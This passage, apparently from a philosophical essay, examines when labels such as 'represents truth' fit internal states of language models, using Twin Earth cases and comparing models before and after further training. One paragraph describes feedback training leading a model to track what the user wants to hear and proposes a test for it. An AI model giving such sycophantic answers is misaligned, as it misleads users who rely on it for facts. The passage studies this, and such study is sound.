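In practice, the requirement about texts is often the easiest to meet, because most models learn from writing about the same world. The Earth and Twin Earth models don't meet it. Suppose we give both models the statement "Water contains hydrogen", which is true on Earth but false on Twin Earth if XYZ contains no hydrogen. Both models will enter the same state. If that state marks the statement as true, the Earth model is right, but the Twin Earth model is wrong on the inherited-reference view. A probe for truth could therefore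 be more accurate on one model than on the other, even though the models are identical.

We could still say that the state represents truth in both models, since it has the same role in each and is sometimes inaccurate. But we could not say that both models represent water, if "water" means H2O. A label for a general property such as truth may therefore apply to both models even when a label for a particular substance does not.

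### One model before and after further training

After further training, a probe may be as accurate as before even though the rest of the network no longer responds to the state. The state would then still carry information about truth, but the model would not use it. The researcher would have to withdraw the label if she identified content by causal role, or if she followed Harding or Williams.

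Conversely, a label may become correct although the state has hardly changed. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people have heard. A pretrained model that still answers "Warsaw" has succeeded at its task, because that is still the most likely next word. A model trained with human feedback that gives the same answer has failed if its training gave it the task of stating facts. If the state behind the answer is almost the same in both models, then on a theory of training functions it might still represent the likely word in the first and the actual capital in the second. The researcher would have to examine how the feedback changed the model's task, because she could not learn this by comparing the two states.

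Training on human feedback could also make a label inaccurate. If raters often reward a model for agreeing with the user, a state that once helped it give true answers may come to track what the user wants to hear. The researcher could test for this by asking the model questions about which the user is plainly wrong. If the state and the model's answers follow the user's opinion instead of the facts, "represents truth" is no longer a good label for the state, even if the old probe still works well on simple statements about capitals.

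Inherited reference may change gradually. Suppose engineers send a copy of the Earth model to Twin Earth and continue its training on letters written there. Its word "water" may slowly come to refer to XYZ, as Oscar's would if he moved there. Because the letters read just like those from Earth, a probe might detect little or no change in the model as this happens.
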